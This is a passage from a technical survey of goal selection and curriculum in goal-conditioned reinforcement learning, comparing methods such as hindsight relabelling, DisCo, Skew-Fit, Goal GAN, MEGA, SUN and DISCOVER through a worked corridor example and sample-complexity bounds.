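This comparison is fairly weak because the two conditions were tested differently. One learning curve shows success across many goal positions, and the other shows success at a single position, which may be easier or harder than average. However, the agent with varied goals learned faster even though it had more to learn.

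The result is also weak evidence about the implicit curriculum, because both agents used relabelling, so both had substitute goals that could shift outward. It suggests instead that variety in the commanded goals is useful. This doesn't always hold, since Liu, Tang and Eysenbach later found tasks where commanding one hard goal works better than commanding a range of goals.

The pick-and-place task provides better evidence that easier goals matter. Once some of the targets were on the table, Andrychowicz and colleagues no longer needed to start episodes with the box in the gripper. However, they mention this only in a footnote and give no success rates.

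The standard benchmark version of the task puts half the targets on the table and the rest up to 45 cm above it. According to Pitis and colleagues, its designers chose this mix so that relabelling alone could solve the task. When Pitis and colleagues placed every target at least 20 cm above the table, relabelling alone failed.

The benchmark version mixes low and high targets throughout training, in no set order. The easy goals therefore have to be available, but they don't have to come first.

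### Raising the target

In the lifting test where ordinary relabelling failed as the targets rose, Pitis and colleagues also trained a second agent, which succeeded at every range of heights, with three runs for each. It used the same basic learning algorithm, but at first it pursued goals in sparsely explored parts of the set it had already achieved, then moved on to the required heights as they came within range. Its success shows that the arm could lift the box that high and that the network could learn how. The ordinary agent lacked practice at the heights in between, because an agent given only goals far above its current ability rarely lifts the box at all.

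### Where growth stalls

Growth slows down sharply when the next achievable goal is too far away for noise to bridge the gap. To see how sharply, suppose that only some cells in the coded corridor count as goals, so that relabelling can store a success only when the agent reaches one of them. The agent must then guess every move between one goal and the next correctly in a single episode. With one attempt per episode, the expected totals are:

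| Cells that count as goals | Expected episodes to reach cell 20 |
|---|---|
| every cell | 40 |
| every 2nd | 40 |
| every 4th | 80 |
| every 5th | 128 |
| every 10th | 2,048 |
| only cell 20 | 1,048,576 |

The corridor is the same length in every row. The agent learns to cross small gaps quickly, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the width of the gap, so one wide gap can take longer than the rest of the corridor.

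*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a theoretical analysis of language models that learn multi-step reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. If the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable, without any schedule. If the range has abrupt jumps, training goes through long plateaus, which could easily be mistaken for permanent failure, before progress resumes.

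Narrow passages have much the same effect as gaps. In an open field, almost any outward step from the edge of the explored area reaches new ground, but at a wall with one doorway, only a step through the doorway does.

Results from two mazes used by Pitis and colleagues suggest that layout can matter more than the number of steps. In one, a point has 50 steps to cross a maze with dead ends and can detect walls only by failing to move through them. In the other, a four-legged robot has 500 steps to get through a U-shaped hallway with two turns and no dead ends. Relabelling alone failed in both. An agent that practised goals of intermediate difficulty solved the hallway, but neither it nor any other comparison agent had meaningful success in the 50-step maze within a million steps.

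In a smaller version of the hallway, relabelling alone was enough because the commanded goals covered the whole maze, so some were always close to states the agent could already reach.

A move that can't be undone can enlarge the achieved set without bringing the agent closer to the goals people want. In a block-stacking task, the agent of Pitis and colleagues often knocked a block onto the floor, which presumably made the rest of the episode useless for stacking. The achieved set still grew, because the floor counted as a new place for the block to be. Since this agent looked for goals it had rarely achieved, it began to pursue block positions off the table, and its performance started to deteriorate after about 5 million steps.

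The reachable region can also shrink if the agent forgets goals it had mastered. In the corridor, forgetting the correct move in cell 3 puts every later cell out of reach. Smaller losses of accuracy matter too, especially for distant cells. To reach cell 20 without a mistake in 90% of attempts, the agent has to make each move correctly 99.5% of the time, whereas 98% is enough for cell 5. The corridor provides regular practice, because every trip to a distant cell passes through all the nearer ones. But in a world with many branches, an agent gets no new experience of the west during a long period of exploring the east.

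Pitis and colleagues relabelled about 10% of their training data with goals from the whole history of training, which may reduce forgetting. This was part of a mix of relabelling rules that did better than the "future" rule in the point maze and in stacking, but they didn't test whether less forgetting was the reason.

### States an agent can discover step by step

Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, study this kind of growth mathematically. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In their setting, the agent receives no rewards and can return to the start at any time with a reset action. It must learn to reach every state it can get to within *L* steps on average.

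In this form, the task can take exponentially long. Suppose 20 random forks in a row lead the agent into one of about a million rooms, and one door in each room leads to a courtyard. A policy that picks the right door in every room always reaches the courtyard in 21 steps. But the agent can't choose its room, so to learn this policy it would have to find the right door in most of those rooms.

Lim and Auer therefore ask only for states that are incrementally reachable. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, show how to build this set in layers. The first layer, *K*₁, contains only the starting state *s*₀. Each later layer is

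$$K_{j+1} = \{\, s : V_{K_j}(s_0 \to s) \le L \,\},$$

where *V* is the smallest average number of steps from *s*₀ to *s* for a policy that acts only in states of *K*ⱼ and resets as soon as it lands anywhere else. The layers grow until nothing new qualifies. The courtyard never does, because no policy reaches any particular room within 21 steps on average.

In the coded corridor with *L* = 20, the first layer is cell 0. A policy that acts only in cell 0 can reach cell 1, so the second layer is cells 0 and 1. The third adds cell 2, and the 21st contains the whole corridor. With *L* = 10, the layers stop growing at cell 10.

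This definition uses average travel time instead of a success rate, but a state that meets it is also in the reachable region as defined earlier if the time limit is long enough. If a policy reaches a state in *L* steps on average, at least 90% of its attempts arrive within 10*L* steps.

### An algorithm that expands the set

Lim and Auer's algorithm, UcbExplore, keeps lists of known states and candidate states. It picks the candidate that looks easiest to reach and tests a policy for it over many episodes. If the policy does well enough, the candidate becomes a known state, and the agent explores from there to find more candidates.

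Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, replace these tests with a model of the environment. Their algorithm, DisCo, repeats four steps:

1. The agent travels to each known state with the policy it has for that state, and tries every action there until it has enough samples. Any new states it lands in become candidates.
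2. It sets aside candidates that no action in a known state leads to with an estimated probability of at least about 1/*L*. Reaching one of these would take more than *L* steps on average.
3. It estimates the shortest route to each remaining candidate and makes optimistic assumptions where it has little data.
4. If the closest candidate seems to be within *L* steps, it becomes a known state. Otherwise the search ends.

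At the end, DisCo recomputes all the policies, because states it added late may offer shortcuts to earlier ones.

DisCo goes to the edge of the region it can already reach and tries every action there, so it doesn't have to find new states by luck while pursuing a distant goal. Unlike the relabelling agents, it also doesn't need to generalise from one goal to another. But it has to treat every state separately, so it can't be used on a robot arm with infinitely many positions.

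The agent can also consider a candidate too early, before it knows the states that lead there. Gajane, Auer and Ortner handle this in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms* by reconsidering rejected candidates whenever a new state becomes known. Their method can use any reinforcement learning algorithm with a suitable performance guarantee, but the method's bound on the number of steps grows faster with the number of states.

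### What the bounds depend on

In the following bounds, *S* is the number of incrementally reachable states, *A* is the number of actions, and Γ is the largest number of these states that a single action can lead to. The accuracy is ε, meaning the agent's final policies must take at most (1 + ε)*L* steps on average.

| Algorithm or result | Steps of exploration, without constants and logarithms |
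|---|---|
| UcbExplore, Lim and Auer | *L*³*SA*/ε³ |
| DisCo, Tarbouriech and colleagues | *L*³*S*Γ*A*/ε² |
| LAE, Chen and colleagues | *LS*Γ*A*/ε² |

Cai, Ma and Du (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* that no algorithm can do better than about *LSA*/ε² in the worst case. Their algorithm, VALAE, nearly matches this bound, but its *S* counts the states within 2*L* steps. In a corridor, this at most doubles the count. In a tree where every state offers two new branches, there are 2,047 states within 10 steps of the start and over 2 million within 20. Chen and colleagues match the lower bound without counting these extra states, but only under an additional assumption about how clearly the agent can tell the layers apart.

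(For UcbExplore, the table gives the bound as Gajane and colleagues state it. Cai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues list it with an extra factor of *S* and Γ, respectively.)

None of these bounds contains an exponential. If the corridor doubles in length, *L* and *S* both roughly double, so the lower bound grows about fourfold and the UcbExplore bound about sixteenfold, while the number of episodes that blind search needs grows by a factor of a million. The total number of states in the environment has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. Chen and colleagues remove even this logarithmic dependence, so their algorithm also works when the number of states is countably infinite.

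The bounds are of little use for predicting how many steps a small problem takes. With ε = 0.1, the 20-move corridor gives 84,000 steps for the lower bound and 336 million for UcbExplore, which is more than the 21 million moves of blind search. The loop's 40 episodes take only 800 moves. Much of the difference arises because the bounds also cover actions with random outcomes, which the agent has to repeat many times to estimate their probabilities. Making an estimate 10 times as accurate takes roughly 100 times as many samples. In the corridor, an action always has the same outcome, so the agent can learn it from one try.

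In simulations by Tarbouriech and colleagues, DisCo found the reachable states faster than UcbExplore in two small worlds, one of which was a combination lock like the corridor.

### A curriculum for a single hard task

These algorithms work out the order of the states themselves. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, ask what an agent gains if someone supplies a good order in advance. They replace one hard task with a sequence of tasks that differ only in their rewards and end with the hard one. Their method, ROLLIN, starts each task with the policy from the previous task. It also starts some episodes in states that this policy tends to visit:

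$$\mu_k = \beta\, d_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\rho$$

Here ρ is the original distribution of starting states, *d*ₖ₋₁ is the distribution of states that the previous task's best policy visits, and β is the share of episodes that start from a state drawn from *d*ₖ₋₁.

The analysis covers tabular policy-gradient learning, in which the agent estimates from samples how to adjust its action probabilities. An earlier analysis showed that such a learner needs a polynomial number of samples if it starts close to the best policy. From an arbitrary start, the bound on the number of updates grows like *S* to the power 2*S*³. If neighbouring tasks in the sequence are similar enough, their solutions are close enough that the learner starts every task near its best policy, and the whole sequence takes polynomial time.

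This result supports the idea that order can help learning itself as well as data collection. However, it compares two upper bounds, and the one without a curriculum is extremely pessimistic. With just three states, its leading term is about 6 × 10²⁵ updates. A tighter bound might exist, so the result doesn't prove that learning without a curriculum takes exponential time.

The theory's conditions are also demanding. The agent needs a nearly optimal policy for the first task, which is easy if the first goal is the starting position. It also needs a non-zero chance of starting in every state, but the corridor agent always starts in cell 0. Finally, the rewards of neighbouring tasks may differ only by an amount on the order of 1/*S*², or about 1/441 for the corridor's 21 cells. Moving a yes-or-no goal from cell 5 to cell 6 changes the reward for entering either cell by 1. A designer could keep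 the differences small enough by shifting the reward in hundreds of steps, but the intermediate rewards would no longer be yes-or-no.

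## Choosing practice goals at the edge of ability

In the corridor, commanding cell 20 every time works well as long as the network takes the agent to the edge of the region it can already reach. This doesn't work in many other tasks. The network's output for a goal far outside its data may be useless, and in a maze, the part of the edge closest to the target may lead to a dead end. The training program can then command goals that the agent can almost reach instead of the target. The rules in this section for choosing these goals assume that nobody knows which direction leads to the target.

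### What each rule would command

Suppose an agent in the coded corridor has made 1,000 visits to cells 1 to 6 and none beyond. The training program also knows how often the agent succeeded when commanded to go to each cell:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 400 | 300 | 200 | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Earlier success rate | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Recent success rate | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 30% | 5% |

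A program that follows the target distribution, as ordinary hindsight replay does, commands cell 20. The other rules command these cells with the following probabilities:

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| past achieved goals, as often as they occurred | 40% | 30% | 20% | 7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| achieved goals, made partly uniform | 30% | 26% | 21% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| achieved goals, made fully uniform | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
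| success rate between 10% and 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| in proportion to learning progress | 0 | 0 | 7% | 57% | 29% | 7% |
| least visited of 100 candidates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 56% | 39% |

Choosing practice goals from past outcomes in proportion to how often they occurred keeps the agent near the start. Most visits are to cells 1 to 3, so most goals are in those cells, and pursuing them produces more visits there. Pitis and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" problem.

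### Evening out the achieved goals

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, counter this by controlling which outcomes the agent keeps. Their agent, DISCERN, learns from screen images and picks its goals at random from a store of 1,024 past images. In the "diverse" version, it occasionally compares a new image with a randomly chosen one from the store. If the old image is more similar to the rest of the store than the new one is, the new one replaces it. This greatly increased the range of states in the store, especially early in training.

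Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, reweight the outcomes instead. If *p*(*g*) is the share of past outcomes that achieved *g*, each outcome gets a weight of *p*(*g*)^α, with α between −1 and 0. The chance of commanding *g* is then proportional to

$$p(g)\cdot p(g)^{\alpha} = p(g)^{1+\alpha}.$$

At α = 0 the goal distribution doesn't change, and at α = −1 every achieved goal is equally likely. The "partly uniform" row in the table uses α = −0.5. Because *p* comes from a learned model that can be badly wrong about rare outcomes, an α closer to 0 is safer but spreads the goals more slowly.

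Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this procedure leads to a uniform distribution over all valid states. The proof assumes that the agent has some chance of visiting every state and that the number of samples per round goes to infinity. Under these assumptions, the agent reaches even cell 20 in the first round, so the theorem doesn't address how long the agent takes to discover a distant goal.

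In a labyrinth with a simulated four-legged robot, Skew-Fit was the only method that made significant progress, while earlier rules for choosing goals mostly picked ones near the start. The reward was the negative distance to the goal, so this experiment didn't test yes-or-no rewards. With Skew-Fit, a physical robot arm learned from camera images to open a door almost perfectly in about five and a half hours. The same learner without reweighting began to open the door only after five hours. Each result comes from one training run.

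Choosing goals uniformly from the achieved set slows exploration as the set grows, because the edge becomes a smaller part of it. Suppose an agent goes to the commanded cell, tries one random move there and ends the episode. If it always goes to the farthest cell it has reached, it needs 38 episodes on average to get from cell 1 to cell 20. If it picks uniformly among the *k* cells it has reached, it goes to the edge only once in *k* episodes on average, and needs 380 episodes on average to reach cell 20.

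### Goals of medium difficulty

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced Goal GAN, which selects goals by success rate. The training program repeats three steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of goals, and the program labels each goal according to whether between 10% and 90% of the attempts succeeded.
2. A generator network learns to produce goals like those inside this band, while a second network learns to tell them apart from the rest.
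3. The agent practises on a new batch, with two thirds of the goals from the generator and one third from earlier rounds to limit forgetting.

The generator creates new goals, so it can include places the agent has never been. In experiments with a four-legged robot, both in the open and in a U-shaped maze, the agent learned faster than one that practised goals drawn uniformly from the whole goal space. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell inside the intended band of difficulty, but a far more resource-intensive version that sampled exactly from that band did only slightly better.

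There is a simple statistical argument for medium difficulty. Let *X* be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *p* be the chance of success. Since *X*² = *X*, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If an agent reaches a goal with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. Twice the variance is the chance that two independent attempts at the goal end differently, which lets the agent compare what worked with what didn't. That chance is 50% at *p* = 0.5, 18% at *p* = 0.1 and 2% at *p* = 0.01.

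For an on-policy learner like the one in Goal GAN, goals that the agent almost never or almost always reaches are nearly useless. Such learners usually subtract the average return from each return before an update. If the return *X* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *p* is the probability of success, the difference is *X* − *p* and its average square is *p*(1 − *p*). When the agent always fails or always succeeds, the difference is zero every time and the policy doesn't change.

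The argument supports a range of success rates around 50%, since rates of 25% and 75% still give three quarters of the maximum variance. The exact limits of the band also hardly matter in Goal GAN, because the program estimates most success rates from at most four attempts. Any lower limit between 0 and 25% therefore gives almost the same labels. In effect, the program keeps goals with at least one success and at least one failure.

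The argument also does not carry over directly to agents that relabel, because they learn from failures too. In the example, the 10% limit rules out a trip to cell 6, which succeeds only 5% of the time but is the trip most likely to discover cell 7.

The variance also doesn't distinguish lack of skill from bad luck. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, ran into this on Frozen Lake, a grid game where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Even the best policy reaches some cells only about half the time. Their medium-difficulty rule gives each region of goals a weight of

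$$w = \frac{1}{(|p - p^*| + 0.01)^n},$$

where *p** is the desired success rate. With *p** = 0.5 and *n* = 1, a goal that the agent has mastered but reaches only half the time because of slipping gets a weight of 100. A goal with a 10% success rate that still has room for improvement gets 2.4. The rule kept sending the agent to goals it could no longer improve on, and it did worse than choosing goals uniformly or by low visit counts. There were only four runs per method, but the explanation follows directly from the formula.

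Åström and colleagues also tracked individual goals during training. The average success rate rose steadily or levelled off, but success on any one goal fluctuated widely, even in a deterministic version of the Mountain Car task. A goal's recent success rate can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent can do now.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) still uses a difficulty band. A separate policy learns to seek out goals that are hard for the agent, and the program then picks at random from those whose difficulty falls between a lower and an upper limit.

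### Learning progress

A program can avoid the Frozen Lake problem by tracking how the success rate on each goal changes. A goal that is mastered, impossible or decided purely by luck has a constant success rate, so it shows no progress.

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, built an algorithm called SAGG-RIAC on this idea. It divides the goal space into regions and scores each attempt by its competence Γ, typically the negative squared distance between the goal and where the robot ended up. The interest of a region depends on its last ζ attempts:

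$$\text{interest} = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{newer half}} \Gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{older half}} \Gamma\right|$$

The absolute value means that a region also becomes interesting when the robot gets worse there, for example after damage to its body. When a region has collected enough attempts, the program splits it so that the two parts differ as much as possible in interest. It then chooses goals in three ways:

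- 70% are random goals in a region picked in proportion to its interest (above that of the least interesting region).
- 20% are random goals from the whole space.
- 10% are close to the goal with the worst result in an interesting region.

The table's learning-progress row applies only the first of these, with success rates as the measure of competence and each cell as a region.

Measuring progress takes many attempts. If success at a goal is pure luck with a 50% chance, the success rates in ten older attempts and ten newer ones will differ by 18 percentage points on average, even though the true rate has not changed. This false progress is largest for goals with a true success rate of 50%, so with few attempts, the rule partly favors goals of medium difficulty. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared the two criteria on the four-legged robot and found that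 they led to very similar learning, but measuring progress needed extra attempts.

### Least-visited goals

The method of Pitis and colleagues, Maximum Entropy Goal Achievement or MEGA, looks at visits instead of success. Their starting point is that every successful run towards a goal passes through that goal, so the agent's stored experience should contain many visits to the target goals. They measure the shortfall with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of target goals and that of achieved goals:

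$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{target}} \,\|\, p_{\text{achieved}}) = \sum_g p_{\text{target}}(g)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}(g)}{p_{\text{achieved}}(g)}$$

If cell 20 is the only target, the divergence is −log *p*_achieved(20). It is infinite until the agent first reaches cell 20, because the probability is zero until then. Reaching cell 7 or even cell 19 for the first time doesn't change it, so at the start the program can't use it to choose which goals to practise.

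MEGA therefore maximises the entropy of the achieved goals, which grows as the agent visits more goals and visits them more evenly:

$$H = -\sum_g p_{\text{achieved}}(g)\, \log p_{\text{achieved}}(g)$$

For the visit counts above, *H* is 1.35. With equal visits to all six cells it would be 1.79, and with equal visits to all 20 cells 3.00. When the buffer holds *N* visits, one more visit to *g* changes the entropy by roughly

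$$\frac{-\log p_{\text{achieved}}(g) - H}{N}.$$

Another visit to cell 6 adds about 0.004, while another visit to cell 1 subtracts 0.0004. A first visit to cell 7 would add about 0.007. (The approximation doesn't cover new goals, so this last figure comes from recalculating the entropy.)

An ideal rule would predict where the agent ends up after each possible command and choose the command with the highest expected gain. Pitis and colleagues tried learning such predictions. The agent then needed slightly fewer steps in a maze, but training took three times as long. As a shortcut, MEGA commands the least-visited goal, which would be the best choice if the agent always ended up exactly at the commanded goal.

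At the start of each episode, the program draws 100 candidates at random from the goals the agent has achieved and removes those that look too hard. It estimates how densely past outcomes cluster around each remaining candidate and commands the one with the lowest density. In the example, cell 6 accounts for only 5 of 1,000 visits, so it is among the 100 candidates 39% of the time. Otherwise the choice usually falls on cell 5. (The table ignores the removal step.)

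The program rejects a candidate goal as too hard if the critic's value for it is below a cutoff, which starts at −3. The cutoff falls by 1 if the agent reached its commanded goal in more than 70% of the last ten episodes, and rises by 1 if it succeeded in fewer than 30%. For a corridor agent that makes no mistakes, a cutoff of −3 admits cells 1 to 4, −4 adds cell 5, and −5 adds cell 6.

An accurate critic gives low values to goals the agent usually misses, so the cutoff can exclude goals at the frontier. In tests, the cutoff slightly slowed learning in one maze but sometimes kept training from collapsing in block stacking.

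Once the agent arrives, it takes the rising share of random actions described earlier, and after about ten arrivals in an episode it moves purely at random. The idea comes from Go-Explore, a 2019 method that resets the environment to a state at the edge of the explored area and explores from there. A MEGA agent instead travels to the edge with its own policy, which also works in environments that can't be reset to an arbitrary state. Exploring after arrival made learning in the maze substantially faster, and in stacking it sometimes let the agent find a solution it otherwise missed.

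Other methods replace the random actions with more purposeful ones. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), the agent continues with a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent heads for the main goal after reaching the frontier.

### Returning to the target goals

If users care about particular goals, the agent shouldn't spread its visits evenly forever. An extended version of MEGA, called OMEGA, commands a target goal with probability

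$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\max\big(-3 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{target}} \,\|\, p_{\text{achieved}}),\; 1\big)}$$

and otherwise uses the MEGA rule. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in Skew-Fit.) With cell 20 as the only target, the probability develops as follows:

| Share of visits to cell 20 | Chance of commanding cell 20 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 62% |
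| 1.8% or more | 100% |

The shift needs no schedule, because it follows from where the agent has been.

### The 2020 results

Pitis and colleagues tested MEGA and OMEGA on four tasks that relabelling alone had failed to solve: the 50-step point maze (PointMaze), the hallway with the four-legged robot (AntMaze), lifting a box at least 20 cm, and stacking two blocks. Both versions solved all four. At the time, nobody had solved this version of the lifting task without demonstrations, or stacking without either demonstrations or a hand-made curriculum.

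They also report that their agent needed almost 100 times less experience on PointMaze than the best earlier result (about 7.5 million steps to reach 90% success), and roughly 10 times less on AntMaze. On a smaller hallway, it needed less than a thousandth of the experience Goal GAN had used.

Much of the last gain came from the learner rather than the choice of goals. Goal GAN used an on-policy learner without relabelling, while Pitis and colleagues used an off-policy learner with relabelling. Their learner was also more than 1,000 times faster than Goal GAN on the small hallway when it used ordinary hindsight replay without MEGA.

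A fairer test keeps the learner the same and changes only the selection rule. Only MEGA and OMEGA then solved PointMaze, but the medium-difficulty rule did about as well as MEGA on AntMaze, which has no dead ends. In PointMaze, the agent using the medium-difficulty rule explored far in a few directions and neglected easier goals that could have opened new paths, while the agent using MEGA spread outward in all directions.

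The comparison still favours MEGA somewhat, because Pitis and colleagues tuned the shared settings for a MEGA agent on PointMaze and then used them for all the rules. They did a small separate search only for the medium-difficulty rule.

In stacking, MEGA's preference for rare outcomes eventually backfired when the agent began pursuing block positions off the table. Drawing candidate goals from past outcomes didn't prevent this, because blocks had already landed on the floor. OMEGA remained stable because it had shifted to the target goals by then.

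Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*, found that early in training OMEGA often pursued unsafe goals, such as points below the table. Their method, like OMEGA, starts from rarely achieved goals, but it estimates how common each one is among the target goals and discards those that are very unlikely to be targets. The method outperformed OMEGA on variants of five robot-arm tasks. It depends on knowing the target distribution, and it would discard a useful intermediate goal that lies far from every target.

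### Combining novelty with reachability

A goal the agent has reached before may be unreachable from where the current episode starts. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two separate rooms, where each episode starts in one of them. If most episodes start in the first room, the least-visited places are in the second. A rule based only on visit counts keeps selecting those places as goals, even when the agent is in the first room and can't reach them.

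SUN scores each candidate by multiplying novelty by reachability:

$$\text{score}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}, \qquad V(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big]$$

Here *n_g* is the number of visits to the goal and τ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach it. If the agent never arrives, γ^τ counts as zero, so an unreachable goal scores zero however rare it is. A high *V* also guarantees a good chance of arriving soon:

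$$\Pr(\tau \le n) \ge V(s,g) - \gamma^{n+1}$$

With γ = 0.98 and *V* = 0.8, for example, the agent arrives within 100 steps at least 67% of the time.

In the corridor example, if successful trips take the shortest route, cell 4 scores 0.0105, cell 5 scores 0.0108 and cell 6 scores 0.0089, so SUN commands cell 5. Cell 6 has a fifth as many visits as cell 5, but the agent reaches it only a sixth as often.

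Since *V* is an estimate and can be wrong, SUN also checks it at every step. If the current goal's value falls below what it was when the goal was chosen, SUN picks a new one. This helps when the agent slips into an area it can't leave, where a rule that commits to one goal per episode would waste the remaining steps.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues compared SUN with two rules that use several critics. AdaGoal, from Tarbouriech and colleagues, commands the goal on which the critics' estimates disagree most. The reasoning, as *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, is that the estimates agree for goals that are always reached or always missed, and disagree for goals that are reached only sometimes. In principle, this also avoids the Frozen Lake problem, because with enough data the estimates will agree even for a goal that is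 reached half the time by luck. The other rule, the undirected version of DISCOVER, adds estimated reachability to disagreement.

Over 20 runs per method in each environment, SUN had an overall coverage score of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for AdaGoal, 0.74 for DISCOVER and 0.40 for random exploration. A version of SUN that kept one goal per episode, without the step-by-step checks, scored 0.83, retaining more than half of the lead over AdaGoal. In two grid worlds with unreachable places, SUN chose those places as goals about an eighth as often as a version that used only visit counts. The visit-count version did well in Mountain Car, where the agent can reach every goal.

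These scores measure how much of the world the agents visited, averaged over training, not how reliably they reached goals they were given. The experiments don't include MEGA itself, whose cutoff is a cruder check on reachability. Visit counts also stop being useful when goals are camera images, because almost every image is new.

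## Steering the growth towards one distant goal

In the corridor, the reachable region can grow in only one direction, so any growth brings it closer to cell 20. In most goal spaces, it can grow in many directions, most of which lead away from the target. A rule like MEGA, which commands rarely visited goals, sends the agent in every direction.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues estimate what this costs. Suppose the goals fill a ball of radius *R* in *m* dimensions, with the agent's start at the centre. Covering the ball with small cubes of side ε takes on the order of

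$$\left(\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)^m$$

cubes. If the target is 10 cube-lengths away, this gives 100 cubes in two dimensions and a million in six. (The exact volumes are about 314 and 5.2 million cubes.) A straight route to the target passes through about 10 cubes in both cases. An agent that explores one new cube per episode could therefore waste about 300 episodes on wrong directions in two dimensions, and about five million in six.

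The dimension of the goal matters here, not that of the state. A simulated four-legged robot may have a state of 27 numbers, but if its goal is a position on the floor, *m* is only 2. This helps explain why MEGA could solve a maze with such a robot without steering its exploration towards the distant goal.

### A score with three parts

DISCOVER, the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, picks practice goals that lead towards the target. In each episode it commands the achieved goal with the highest score:

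$$\alpha\,\big[V(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\big[V(g,g^*) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^*)\big]$$

Here *s*₀ is the start, *g* is the candidate and *g** is the target. *V* is the average of the estimates from the agent's six critics, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the critics disagree. With a reward of −1 per step, *V* is roughly minus the number of steps.

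*V*(*s*₀, *g*) measures achievability, and is high if the agent can reach the candidate quickly. σ(*s*₀, *g*) measures novelty. The critics start with different random weights, and their estimates converge only for goals with plenty of data, so the estimates differ most near the frontier. The second bracket measures relevance, and is high if the candidate seems close to the target or if the critics' estimates of that distance differ widely.

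In practice, the uncertainty about the second leg made no significant difference. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore replaced σ(*g*, *g**) with σ(*s*₀, *g*) in their main experiments. With β = 1, the score becomes

$$\alpha\,V(s_0,g) + (1-\alpha)\,V(g,g^*) + \sigma(s_0,g).$$

Suppose the agent has three candidates. A is near the start, B is further towards the target, and C is as far from the start as B but in the wrong direction.

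| Candidate | Steps from start | Disagreement | Steps on to target | Score, α = 0.1 | Score, α = 0.9 | Score without relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 40 | −35.0 | −11.0 | −8 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 28 | −23.2 | −16.8 | −16 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 45 | −38.5 | −18.5 | −16 |

With α = 0.1, the agent goes to B. Without the relevance term, B and C score the same, and A scores highest because it is easy. Yang and colleagues saw this bias when they tested the undirected version against SUN. In Mountain Car, that version mostly selected goals close to the start. They suspect that β gave too little weight to novelty. They didn't test the version with a target.

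The table also shows that a high α makes the commanded goals easier. DISCOVER uses this to keep the success rate *p* on commanded goals near a chosen level *p**, by changing α after each episode:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + 0.01\,(p^* - p)$$

The program measures *p* over the last 64 to 128 episodes and keeps α between 0 and 1. If the agent fails too often, α rises and the goals get easier. (Diaz-Bone and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, but their description and results fit this version.) A *p** of about 50% worked best. On average, α rose from 0 to about 0.15 and fell again once the agent could reach the target.

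In the ant mazes, every *p** tested worked better than a fixed α. Fixing α at 0 made the goals too hard, and fixing it at 0.5 made them too easy. The goals were too easy at 0.5 because the steps already taken and the steps remaining on a shortest route always add up to the same total. With equal weights, the two distances together contribute the same amount to the score all along the route, and only the critics' disagreement makes goals further ahead score better.

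### A bound that leaves out the volume

Under certain assumptions, Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that the number of episodes *N* until the target becomes achievable is, with high probability, at most

$$N \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{D\,d^2}{\alpha\,(1-2\alpha)^2\,(1-\alpha)^3\,\kappa^3}\right).$$

*D* is the number of steps from the start to the target under the best policy, *d* is the number of features that describe a goal, and κ is the rate at which the achievable region expands. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. A goal is achievable if the agent reaches it with probability at least α, a threshold far below reliable success.

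The proof follows the best route to the target in strides of κ′ = (1 − α)κ steps. One stride reduces the remaining distance by κ′ and adds at most κ′ to the distance from the start. The true score therefore rises by at least

$$(1-\alpha)\kappa' - \alpha\kappa' = (1-2\alpha)\kappa',$$

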